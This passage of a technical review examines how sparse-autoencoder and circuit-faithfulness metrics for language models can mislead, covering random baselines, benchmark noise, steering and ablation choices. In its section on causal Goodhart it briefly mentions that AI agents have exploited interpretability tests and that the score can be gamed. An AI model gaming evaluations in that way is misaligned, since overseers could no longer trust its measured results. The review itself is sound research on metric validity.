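The abstract reports that the random versions match trained SAEs, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. The 0.69 and 0.73 come from different random versions, and no version matched the trained SAE on every test. Across layers and models, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing with one latent and 20 of 30 on editing. The gap on probing with five latents was fairly large.

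Some of the ties on editing are also uninformative. On Llama-3-8B, a random SAE that explained none of the variance scored 0.485 on editing, and the trained SAE of the same type scored only 0.527, so the test can barely separate good SAEs from bad ones there. The table's results come from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, where scores went as low as 0.40, so the tie between the trained SAE and the one with a nearly random decoder is more troubling.

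Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than of SAEs. They recommend training the three random versions alongside any new SAE and judging the SAE by how much it outscores them. By that measure, the 0.90 reported above would become a lead of 0.02, based on a single run.

### Do describable latents steer better?

One practical use of latents is steering, in which a researcher adds a latent's decoder direction to the model's activations and checks whether the output moves towards the latent's concept. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models, covering five SAE types and L0 values from about 50 to 820. They computed the SAEBench interpretability score for each SAE, steered with 100 of its latents, and had a language model rate how well the outputs expressed the concept,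 followed the instruction and read as fluent text.

Kendall's tau between the SAEs' interpretability and steering scores was 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Tau is the share of SAE pairs that both scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders, so the more interpretable SAE of a pair was also better at steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

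The association depended on sparsity. It was 0.54 at an L0 of about 50, fell to 0.18 at 160, and was slightly negative at 520 and above. Each figure comes from only 15 SAEs, and only the first was statistically significant. But if the right L0 for a layer of Gemma-2-2b is 200 or more, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated, the score is least informative about steering in the range where SAEs may work best.

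Wang and colleagues then selected the latents that most changed how confident the model was in its next token. This improved steering by 53% on average over an earlier selection method. How much an SAE's steering improved had almost no association with its interpretability score. The researchers conclude that interpretability is irrelevant for the latents that steer best. But SAEs that already steered well may have had less room to improve, which would weaken the association even if interpretability still mattered.

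*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL. It found that even the most confident descriptions had high error rates, and that the neurons they described had little or no causal effect on the model's use of the named concept.

The score can also miss latents that matter. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation but fires on texts with no simple pattern. EleutherAI found one that fires on assorted function words and punctuation and promotes "she" and "her". Selecting SAEs by this score would tend to remove such latents, even though their role in the model is easy to describe.

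### Proposed repairs

A low score may reflect a bad description of a good latent. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) therefore drops the description. The judge sees five short texts and has to find the "intruder", the one on which the latent does not fire. The other four come from the same tenth of the latent's range of firing strengths, so weak firings count as much as strong ones. The intruder comes from texts that activate other latents.

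Compared with 20% for guessing, human judges averaged 65% on 56 latents from a small language model, and 78% on the strongest activations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores, compared with 0.69 for fuzzing, though the human raters in the fuzzing study had a different task from the model. A version that needs much less compute, because it compares texts by numerical similarity instead of asking a judge, often scored close to chance.

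Intruder detection removes the explainer as a source of error and stops strong firings from dominating the score. It still measures only firing, and Paulo and Belrose themselves note that scoring by firing is purely correlational. A latent that fires only on "dog" would probably get a perfect score, because the judge only has to find the text where the marked word isn't "dog".

In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) propose a framework of "atomic interpretable units" for judging a whole dictionary. Each latent should stand for one concept, and each concept should have one latent. They argue that the usual average over latents is misleading because a few latents account for much of the activity. In the SAEs they examined, the ten latents that fired most often typically supplied 7.8% of all activation on an input.

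They therefore report scores separately for latents that make up a large or small share of the activity. Their judge reads a latent's description and ranks three texts, on which the latent fires weakly, moderately and strongly. The judge got 61.8% of rankings exactly right for the most active quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest, where guessing would give 17%. The difference is small and did not appear in Gated and JumpReLU SAEs, but it persisted when they changed the explainer and the judge.

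A good description of when a latent fires can be misleading about what the latent does. In one of their cases, an SAE on Pythia-160M has one latent that fires on "the" and another that fires on possessives such as "whose". Both would be easy to describe, and the descriptions would suggest different roles. But their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either direction to the model's activations changed its predictions in nearly the same way.

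Some scores test a description against the latent's effect on the model's output. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), a judge receives the description and three sets of texts, one that the model generated with the latent amplified and two that it generated with random other latents amplified. The description passes if the judge picks the right set. Paulo and colleagues measured how much more likely the judge rates a description after reading text generated with the latent amplified. Latents from a trained SAE scored clearly higher than those from a randomly initialized one. Fuzzing scores in their study had a slight negative association with this measure, so a score based on effects adds information. However, a latent can have a clear effect when amplified and still play little part in the model's ordinary computation.

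### Why the main failure is causal

In most SAE types, the encoder alone determines when a latent fires. Setting a latent's decoder direction to zero would remove its entire contribution to the reconstruction without changing its interpretability score. The score can therefore rise without progress toward the goal, at ordinary levels as well as extreme ones, which makes this a case of causal Goodhart. It is the intermediary variant, because a latent that only tracks a word in the text also fires coherently.

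Training limits how far the two can diverge, because the reconstruction loss favors latents whose output improves the reconstruction when they fire. The experiments with nearly random decoders suggest that this limit is loose. None of these studies trained an SAE to maximize the interpretability score, so they show that the score can be gamed this way but not how far an optimizer would go in doing so. AI agents have already exploited other interpretability tests.

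The automated interpretability score has some validity, since random encoders and meaningless inputs both lower it, and it has a weak positive association with steering. But it may be close to invalid for choosing between two good SAEs with scores of 0.88 and 0.90. Karvonen and colleagues note that it often separates SAE types poorly.

Specificity could produce an extremal failure. A latent that fires on one coherent topic is easier to describe than one that mixes five, and is probably closer to a real feature. But if a method keeps making latents more specific, it ends with one latent per word, each perfectly described but of little use for understanding the model. Larger dictionaries tend to have more specific latents, and Paulo and colleagues found that they scored higher. Researchers could test for an extremal failure by widening the dictionary step by step and plotting the latents' causal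 effects against the score. If the effects rose and then fell as the score increased, that would support calling the failure extremal. The single-token latents found so far are poor evidence for it, because they are common in random models with ordinary scores.

Zhang and Wang point out that a random test sample may contain no firings of a very rare latent, so a judge that always answers "no" is right every time, whatever the description. SAEBench prevents this by adding texts in which the latent fires. But if the latent fires only a dozen times in the whole sample, those texts may be near copies of the ones the explainer saw. Scores based on so few firings are also noisy, so part of a rare latent's high score may be a regressional Goodhart effect that would disappear with more text.

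The clearest extremal case occurs in tests of a latent's effect. Moderate amplification makes the effect easier to see, but enough amplification makes the model produce much the same output whatever the prompt, which is trivial to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare latents only when amplifying them changes the model's predictions by the same amount.

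## Noise and validity of SAE benchmark scores

Automated interpretability scores ignore what a latent writes into the model, but SAEBench also has scores that depend on it. To choose between SAEs by any of these scores, researchers need to know how much a score changes when they repeat the test and whether better SAEs actually score higher. Chanin checked both in a 2026 audit of the benchmark. Besides automated interpretability, the audit covered four kinds of test:

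- Sparse probing, as before, measures how well a classifier can detect a known concept from a few latents.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) measures whether ablating the latents for one class, such as nurses, damages a probe for that class more than probes for other classes.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) measures how far ablating the latents for an unwanted concept, such as gender, repairs a probe that wrongly relies on it.
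- RAVEL, like the causal editing test with Tokyo and Paris, measures whether changing latent values alters one fact about an entity without altering others.

Karvonen and colleagues calculate SCR by training a probe to tell professors from nurses on data in which every professor is a man and every nurse a woman. They then ablate the N latents most closely tied to gender and test the probe on balanced data:

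SCR = (A(ablated) − A(biased)) / (A(ideal) − A(biased))

where A is accuracy and the ideal probe is one trained without the bias. If the biased probe gets 60% right, the ideal probe 95% and the repaired probe 74%, SCR is 14/35, or 0.4. TPP is a difference between two losses of accuracy. If ablating the "nurse" latents costs the nurse probe 12 points and the other probes an average of 3, TPP is 0.09.

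### Repeating the tests on one SAE

Chanin ran each test five times with different random seeds on the same SAE, so any variation in scores came from the test. The SAE had about 65,000 latents and came from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. In the table, "variation" is the standard deviation divided by the mean, and the last column is the smallest difference between two single-run scores that is significant at the 5% level. The sae-probes version of sparse probing uses 113 datasets instead of five.

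| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Variation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| RAVEL (disentanglement) | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, N = 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
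| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |

In the full results, TPP at N = 10 varies by 39%. These percentages depend on how far the mean is from zero, so they can differ even when the standard deviations are almost the same, as they are for TPP at N = 50 and SCR at N = 500. Automated interpretability looks very stable partly because a judge that always answers "no" already scores 0.71. Relative to the 0.13 above that baseline, its variation is about 3%.

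The last column equals 3.93 standard deviations. With a known standard deviation, 2.77 would be enough, but five runs give only a rough estimate, and the true value could be 0.6 to 2.9 times as large. By Chanin's formula, averaging three runs of each SAE lowers the threshold to about 2.3 standard deviations. (Chanin gives 1.6, which appears to leave out the correction for so few runs.)

### The best of a hundred equal SAEs

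These thresholds apply to a comparison of two SAEs. A researcher who tries many SAEs and keeps the best needs a larger margin. Suppose 100 SAEs are equally good and the noise is normal. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected lead of the winner is

automated interpretability: 2.51 × 0.004 ≈ 0.010

TPP at N = 50: 2.51 × 0.021 ≈ 0.053

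The TPP winner is no better than the other SAEs, but its score appears to be more than 50% above the average of 0.094. If one SAE were better by 0.02, it would still come first less than one time in ten. The 0.010 lead in automated interpretability is half the gap that Korznikov and colleagues found between a trained SAE and one with nearly random decoder directions.

The winning SAE's lead from noise grows slowly with the number of SAEs tried. For TPP, it is about 0.032 with 10 SAEs and 0.068 with 1,000. Evaluating the winner once more with a new seed removes this lead on average.

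### Scores during training

For the second part of the audit, Chanin trained four SAEs (BatchTopK and Matryoshka, each with k = 50 and k = 100) on 1.5 billion tokens and tested them repeatedly during training. Most scores rose, but TPP and SCR at N = 500 fell for all four SAEs, as if training made the SAEs worse.

Longer training could reduce an SAE's ability to isolate concepts even as its reconstruction improves, so a falling score does not by itself prove that a metric is wrong. N = 500 is also far from the N = 20 that Karvonen and colleagues use for their main results. At N = 20, TPP rose for three of the four SAEs, but SCR still fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, as it did at N = 10.

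Researchers usually compare SAEs that are more alike than these. Chanin therefore trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, using three seeds for each, and calculated how much of each score's variance came from the choice of variant. The rest came from the training seed or from fluctuations during a run. The choice of variant accounted for more than 20% of the variance in only 7 of 34 metrics. Pure noise reached that level in fewer than one in 1,000 simulations.

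Even seven may be too high a count of the scores that separate similar SAEs. Mean squared error, variance explained and cosine similarity measure nearly the same thing, and a fourth score is the share of latents that are alive. The others are two versions of sae-probes and RAVEL's disentanglement score. For RAVEL, the training seed accounted for 26% of the variance and the variant for 25%, and the ranking of the variants was hardly consistent across the three seeds. The scores that best separate similar SAEs are therefore mostly reconstruction error and the dead-latent count, both of which can improve without better latents.

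For nine metrics, including SCR and TPP at N = 10, each of the three seeds produced a different winner. Chanin points out that this would happen 38% of the time if winners were random, so the count adds little evidence, but it illustrates the risk of choosing a training method from one run.

### Synthetic SAEs of known quality

A stable score can still measure the wrong thing. To test whether benchmark scores track true quality, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench-16k, the synthetic data with known features, using five SAE types at seven L0 values. The table shows rank correlations between benchmark scores and two measures of true quality, MCC for latent directions and F1 for latent firing.

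| Score | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | +0.70 | +0.31 |
| Sparse probing, 16 latents | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| TPP, N = 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, N = 500 | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, N = 10 | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR, N = 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

The rows for sparse probing cover tasks in which the probe detects a single feature that the SAE is large enough to learn. Chanin counts a score as valid if it tracks either measure, which is a lenient standard. Sparse probing meets it, but with 16 latents nearly every SAE has a probe accuracy above 99% while MCC ranges from 0.56 to 0.79, so the score can hardly distinguish a good SAE from a very good one. Some of the score's correlation with MCC may come from L0, since a higher L0 can help a probe and tends to raise MCC slightly.

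The most damaging result is that better SAEs tend to get lower SCR scores at N = 500. A plausible explanation is that a good SAE stores the unwanted concept in one latent, so most of the other 499 ablations remove information the probe needs. In a worse SAE, the concept is spread over many latents, so removing hundreds of them still helps.

Chanin also built a perfect SAE from the true features. At N = 10, where SCR otherwise looks sound, the perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. On three variants of the synthetic data, the correlation between SCR at N = 10 and MCC ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. Chanin considers this range too wide to be noise, but each variant had only five trained SAEs and a single run, so chance could explain much of it.

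TPP at N = 500 is harder to judge. It fell during training on a real model, which is evidence against its validity, but it correlates positively with MCC on synthetic data. Karvonen and colleagues had already noticed that TPP, unlike most of their metrics, was not clearly higher for SAEs on trained models than for SAEs on random ones. They cautioned that this comparison is unreliable because probes on a random model start from a lower accuracy.

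The audit has limits, most of which Chanin states. The training tests use only one model, Gemma-2-2b, and the validity tests use only SynthSAEBench-16k. The four large training runs used one seed each, and the Matryoshka runs may have been too short to converge. The variance split uses three seeds, the minimum needed, so the individual shares are imprecise. RAVEL and automated interpretability need a real language model or real text, so nobody has checked them against known features. A metric that passes every test could still be biased on a real model.

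### Stable scores that ignore the decoder

One of Chanin's controls shows a weakness in the most stable scores. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of an SAE for Gemma-2-2b, so that each latent fired on the same inputs as before but wrote another latent's direction. The shuffled SAE no longer describes what the model represents.

| Score | Original SAE | Decoder shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 |
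| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.046 | 0.004 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.208 | −0.002 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 |

Chanin recommends sae-probes as the most reliable metric and advises against TPP and SCR. That advice is reasonable for comparing encoders, but TPP and SCR can detect a ruined decoder and sae-probes cannot. RAVEL is the only score in the table that is both stable and sensitive to the decoder. A researcher who plans to steer or edit a model with an SAE needs a test like RAVEL in addition to sae-probes.

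### Regressional failures and invalid scores

The lead of the best of 100 equal SAEs is regressional Goodhart in its simplest form, and more seeds or more data reduce it.

SCR at N = 500, by contrast, counts as an invalid score. It fails the first condition of the labeling rule because its correlation of −0.64 comes from SAEs that nobody had tuned for SCR. Averaging over more seeds would only make the wrong ranking more stable. Optimizing less would not help either, because even mild selection on SCR favors worse SAEs. TPP at N = 10 also seems invalid, since it is uncorrelated with MCC and negatively correlated with F1.

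SCR at N = 10 looks more like an extremal failure. It correlates with MCC among trained SAEs but scores a perfect SAE too low, so raising the score far enough might move an SAE away from the true features. The evidence for this comes from a single perfect SAE, and no one has optimized an SAE for SCR to see where the correlation fails. The shuffled decoder, by contrast, shows that sparse probing has the same causal weakness as the automated interpretability score.

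### SAEs against simple baselines

A benchmark can rank SAEs correctly without showing that the best one is useful. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether SAEs help with 113 yes-or-no classification tasks based on a language model's activations, such as recognizing front-page headlines. They compared probes on up to 128 SAE latents against five methods applied directly to the activations, including logistic regression.

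The researchers chose the best method for each task on validation data and measured it on separate test data, so that methods would not get credit for scoring well by chance. SAE probes scored best on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding them to the available methods slightly lowered average test performance. They also brought no meaningful gain with scarce data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels, although the researchers had expected interpretable latents to help in these conditions.

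The SAE probes' win rate also depended on the baselines. SAE probes that read only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. When the researchers let SAE probes use every token, the win rate against last-token baselines rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also use every token, so most of the apparent improvement came from the extra tokens rather than the SAE. A win rate against a weak baseline is therefore open to causal Goodhart.

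A latent can score well even if it detects only a narrow concept. One latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99 (the chance that a probe ranks a positive example above a negative one). Its AUC was only 0.64 on French translations because it did not fire on the French phrase at all. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar problem in 2025. Their SAEs were worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike the training data, so the team deprioritized basic SAE research.

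Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE types released over about 14 months. Newer types did slightly better at probing, but the trend was not statistically significant. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the same project, concludes that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for the tasks researchers care about. The sae-probes benchmark, the most reliable way to rank SAEs, grew out of this work and uses a task on which logistic regression usually beats them. But Kantamneni and colleagues stress that probing is also a proxy for usefulness, and that even a model's true features might give a probe only a small advantage.

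Probing requires labeled examples, which favors supervised methods. Steering is a more natural use for latents that already have descriptions. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both uses with 500 concepts at each of four sites in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. A language model rated each steered output on concept, instruction-following and fluency, as in the study by Wang and colleagues. The combined score ranged from 0 to 2.

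| Method | Steering score | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labeled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

Difference in means subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. It needs only 144 examples per concept, yet it beat the SAEs at both detection and steering. Choosing latents with labeled examples nearly closed the gap in detection but did not improve steering, so how well a latent detected a concept poorly predicted how well it steered. Wu and colleagues partly blame the automated descriptions, which tend to name individual tokens and miss broader concepts.

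Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, followed up on this explanation. They matched latents in Gemma-2-9B to the tags users give their posts on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. They kept only the 50 best matches per forum and chose a steering strength for each latent. With tags from several forums, SAEs steered about as well as the LoRA baseline in AxBench, but less well than prompting. The selection included a measure of each latent's effect on the model's output, but leaving it out made only a modest difference. In this experiment, latents that fired on the right texts usually steered towards the right concept too.

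The two results are compatible. Wu and colleagues started with a list of concepts and needed a latent for each, while Jørgensen and Hansen could drop any concept without a good match. Jørgensen and Hansen's concepts may also have been easier, since prompting did better on them too. They did not retrain LoRA on the new concepts. Their result shows that some latents steer well, but not that an SAE will have a good latent for a concept someone needs.

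They also found that L0 made little difference to steering, and contrasted this with Wang and colleagues' finding that interpretability and steering were most closely associated at low L0. However, the studies measured different things. SAEs can steer equally well at two L0 values even if the interpretability score predicts which SAEs steer best at only one of them.

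## Circuit faithfulness under zero, mean and resampling ablation

SAE benchmarks mostly measure what individual latents detect or change, while circuits are usually tested on a whole task. Researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the model's performance remains. The faithfulness score depends on the circuit, the values that replace the ablated activations, and the formula that converts the result into a percentage.

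### Two formulas

Both common formulas start from a measure of performance m, usually a difference between two logits. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before converting scores into probabilities. Logit difference recovered is a plain ratio:

logit difference recovered = m(circuit) / m(full model)

Arora and colleagues used the normalized version as their faithfulness score for verb agreement. It subtracts m(nothing), the performance with every node ablated, from both numbers before taking the same ratio.

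A logit difference recovered score of 100% means the circuit performs exactly as well as the full model. A score above 100% means the circuit favors the right answer more strongly than the full model does, and a negative score means it favors the wrong answer.

The plain ratio of circuit to model performance counts any performance that survives full ablation. Suppose a model is 60% accurate on a task with three equally common answers. A circuit that only guesses is right a third of the time, so it recovers 56% of the model's accuracy even though its normalized score is zero.

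Normalization corrects for this only if the baseline ablates the same kinds of components as the circuit test. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), the circuit test replaces only MLP neurons from layer 16 onwards. The baseline also replaces all earlier neurons and all attention heads. A circuit with no neurons could therefore score above zero, because the attention heads would still be working.

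### What each ablation removes

Zero ablation removes everything a component contributes, including any part that is the same on every input. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average over a set of reference inputs. Resampling ablation substitutes its value on another input, usually a corrupted prompt that resembles the original but calls for a different answer. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that mean and resampling ablation remove only the information that varies across the reference inputs.

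For example, suppose a prompt asks which sport an athlete plays, and m is the model's logit for "football". Two parts of the model add to this logit, so m = u + v, and the proposed circuit is u. On the original prompt, about a football player, u is 1 and v is 3.5, so the full model reaches 4.5. On a corrupted prompt about a basketball player, u is −1 and v is 2.5. In the table, mean ablation averages over both prompts and resampling ablation uses the corrupted one.

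| Ablation | Replacement for v | Circuit output | Performance recovered | Output with u and v ablated | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1 | 22% | 0 | 22% |
| Mean | 3 | 4 | 89% | 3 | 67% |
| Resampling | 2.5 | 3.5 | 78% | 1.5 | 67% |

The part v contributes a constant 3, which might reflect that the answer must be a sport, and a term of plus or minus 0.5 that depends on the athlete. Zero ablation removes both, so the circuit accounts for only 1 of the 4.5. Mean and resampling ablation leave the constant in place, so the plain ratio counts it toward the circuit's score. The normalized score subtracts the constant and gives the circuit's share of what varies with the athlete, which is 1 of 1.5 under mean ablation and 2 of 3 under resampling.

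The gap between 89% and 78% comes from the choice of reference inputs. If the mean were taken over only corrupted prompts, v would be 2.5 and the score would also be 78%. When a model's output is a simple sum, as here, mean and resampling ablation agree on average if they use the same reference inputs. If they disagree in a real model with the same reference inputs, the model's output must depend nonlinearly on the replaced values.

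The reference inputs also determine what mean ablation removes. An average over general web text would contain little information about the prompt asking for a sport, so replacing activations with that average would remove nearly as much of the task as zero ablation does.

Resampling from a closely matched prompt has the opposite problem, because it keeps everything the two prompts share. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a coding task in which both prompts of a pair use the same variable name, so the test does not measure the part of the circuit that copies the name. Resampling made good scores easier to get than mean ablation did, but the resulting circuits were unsatisfying.

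### The published 87% and its alternatives

The best-studied circuit in a language model performs indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should continue with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues described this circuit in 2022 and reported that it recovered 87% of the model's logit difference between the two names.

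Miller and colleagues identified six choices behind any such number:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Granularity | Attention heads and MLPs, single neurons, or SAE latents |
| Component | Nodes, edges between nodes, or whole paths from input to output |
| Replacement value | Zero, mean, value on another input, or random noise |
| Token positions | All positions, or only those where the circuit does not use the component |
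| Direction | Destroy the signal in a run on the original prompt, or restore it in a run on a corrupted prompt |
| Set | Ablate the circuit itself, or everything outside it |

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two made all six choices the same way. The choices also interact. If a researcher runs the model on a corrupted prompt and restores the original activations inside the circuit, the restored signal can leave the circuit and reach the output through other parts of the model. If the researcher instead runs the original prompt and ablates every edge outside the circuit, the signal can only pass through the circuit. Both experiments measure how close the output is to the full model's, but only the second isolates the circuit.

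The published test replaced the activations of nodes outside the circuit, at specific token positions, with their means over prompts that contained three unrelated names. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead of nodes, the score rose substantially. Ablating edges at specific positions is closest to how the circuit was defined, yet the median score was well over 100%. This suggests that the circuit leaves out parts of the model that work against the right answer. Ablating at every position consistently lowered the score, and some combinations of choices gave scores below 0%.

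Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation with the same kind of reference prompts. The difference was statistically significant for nodes but not for edges. Both ablations remove the same information, since they keep only what those prompts have in common, so the difference in scores is evidence of a nonlinear response.

The score also depends on the number of reference prompts. The published test averaged over about seven per sentence template, and the score kept rising as Miller and colleagues added more. A mean over a few prompts still contains traces of the names in them, which probably push the model towards wrong answers. In the example with u and v, the size of the reference set would make no difference on average.

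The order of averaging also changes the faithfulness score. Kevin Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's average logit difference by the full model's average. Averaging the per-prompt ratios instead gives substantially higher scores. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the averages gives 100%, while averaging the ratios of 75% and 200% gives 137.5%.

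The ratios for the middle half of individual prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. Such values arise when the full model's logit difference between the two names is close to zero. If that difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, the ratio is 10,000%. Scores were also systematically higher for one order of the names than for the other. A circuit can therefore match the model on average while behaving differently on many individual prompts, and Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

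They found similar problems in two other circuits, one of which completes argument names in Python documentation. When they ablated the edges outside this circuit, it scored much better with mean ablation than with resampling ablation. Its scores fell sharply when they ablated its components at every token position not specified in its definition, so the circuit seems to rely on computation at those positions.

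The other circuit recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Its accuracy was 0% under resampling, because every corrupted prompt named an athlete from a different sport and pulled the answer towards that sport. However, the circuit was meant to show where the model recalls the fact, not to describe the whole computation. Ablating the circuit itself destroyed performance under both types of ablation, which supports the claim that the recall happens there.

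### A known circuit that changes with the ablation

Testing ablations on a model with a known algorithm might show which one is right. Tracr compiles a short program directly into the weights of a small transformer, so researchers know what each part does. One such program outputs, at every position, the fraction of characters so far that are "x".

An attention head in the second layer of this model uses its edge from the input only to get each token's position, which is the same for every input. Resampling leaves this information intact, so ablating the edge changes nothing and the edge is not part of the circuit. Zero ablation destroys the information, so the circuit must include the edge, even though the program and weights are the same.

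This difference had already affected a benchmark. Arthur Conmy and colleagues had tested three automatic circuit-finding methods on this model and a second compiled one. Their methods used resampling ablation, but they took the circuits required under zero ablation as the correct answer, and no method fully recovered them. Miller and colleagues instead took the circuits required under resampling ablation as the correct answer, and changed two of the methods to ablate edges rather than nodes. All three methods then recovered the circuits perfectly. Part of the apparent failure therefore came from using one type of ablation to search for circuits and another to define the correct ones. Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts alone does not define an optimal circuit.

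### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose a way to choose the replacement value. They distinguish two ways an ablation can damage performance. Deletion removes information about the input that the model needs. Spoofing inserts misleading information, so the model treats the input as a different one or receives contradictory signals.

To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, they replace a component by the constant that does the least damage:

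a* = the value of a that minimizes the average loss(model with the component set to a, full model)

Here the loss measures how much the two models' predictions differ. Gradient descent starts from the mean and finds a*. No other replacement that ignores the input can give a lower average loss, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants, and the average loss of a mixture cannot be lower than that of its best constant.

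For the median attention head or MLP on the indirect-object task, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. Li and Janson attribute the extra damage from the other methods to spoofing. If they are right, most of the damage from a typical zero ablation comes from the inserted value rather than the loss of the component.

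The choice of ablation also affects how good published circuits look. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit Li and Janson found had 29% lower loss than the hand-built indirect-object circuit with the same number of edges. Under the other ablations they tested, circuits with fewer edges than the hand-built one had 84–85% lower loss. They argue that the hand-built circuit came from a careful study of the mechanism and probably contains the important parts, so if an ablation makes it look poor, the problem is likely the ablation.

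This argument assumes that the hand-built circuit is good, which is what a faithfulness score is supposed to test. The method also fits its constants to make the ablated model perform well, and its definition doesn't restrict them to a component's usual range. Some of the low loss may therefore come from the constants instead of the circuit. However, the rule is the same for every circuit, so a researcher cannot pick the replacement that suits a particular result.

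### Do different ablations pick out the same parts?

The choice of ablation can change which components appear to matter, which researchers often care about more than the exact percentage. In Gemma-2-2B, an SAE latent in layer 12 fires when a word or phrase repeats. Zero-ablating one attention head in the same layer reduced the latent's activation by 57%, which made the head look like its main source. Mean-ablating the head increased the activation by 7%. The latent may depend on the head's constant average output, or an output of exactly zero may disrupt the model in some unrelated way. The two ablations alone cannot distinguish these explanations. The two methods do not always conflict, since both reduced a related latent's activation by about 30% when applied to a different head.

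In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026) found a case where the choice of ablation method changes which of two sets of attention heads looks more faithful. They identified a circuit of about 53 of Llama-3.2-3B's 672 heads for classifying text as positive, neutral or negative. They compared it with an equal number of heads whose estimated relevance was close to zero. Faithfulness in the table is the share of the full model's accuracy that remains when only the selected heads are active. Knockout is the share of accuracy lost when the selected heads are ablated. All values are averages over Indonesian and four related languages.

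| Heads | Faithfulness, mean ablation | Faithfulness, zero ablation | Knockout, mean ablation | Knockout, zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 91% | 64% | 30% | 16% |
| Near-zero relevance | 62% | 70% | 6% | 6% |

Under zero ablation, the supposedly irrelevant heads have a higher faithfulness score than the circuit. Nur'aini and colleagues suggest that other components are redundant or that ablation removes heads that interfere with the task. They consider knockout more informative in this test, and the circuit does better on that measure under both ablations. The mean-ablation scores are not a neutral comparison, because they pruned the circuit using faithfulness and knockout under mean ablation. Their faithfulness score is also a ratio of accuracies on a task with three answers, so guessing could account for much of the 62% and 70%.

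Other results change less with the choice of ablation. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied models that learn from examples to add one to every sum. Ablating one group of heads returned the models to ordinary addition on every problem, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or a value specific to each input. For *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ran their main experiments with zero ablation, then repeated them with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions.

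Even when every ablation shows that a circuit matters, the circuit may not be specific to the task it is supposed to explain. Across six tasks and five models, Li and Subramani found that ablating a circuit made of whole attention heads and MLPs hurt performance on its own task about as much as ablating another task's circuit did. With one of their two methods for finding circuits, the average difference was 0.7 percentage points of accuracy.

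Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, tested fixed sets of attention heads in Pythia-410M under eight replacement rules. The heads affect how the model's preference between two answers changes with how often two symbols appear in the prompt, and the tests covered four orderings of the symbols. The heads influenced the preference under every rule, but there was no ordering for which ablating them removed the target 85% of the effect under all eight. It is therefore much safer to claim that these heads matter than that they pass a particular threshold.

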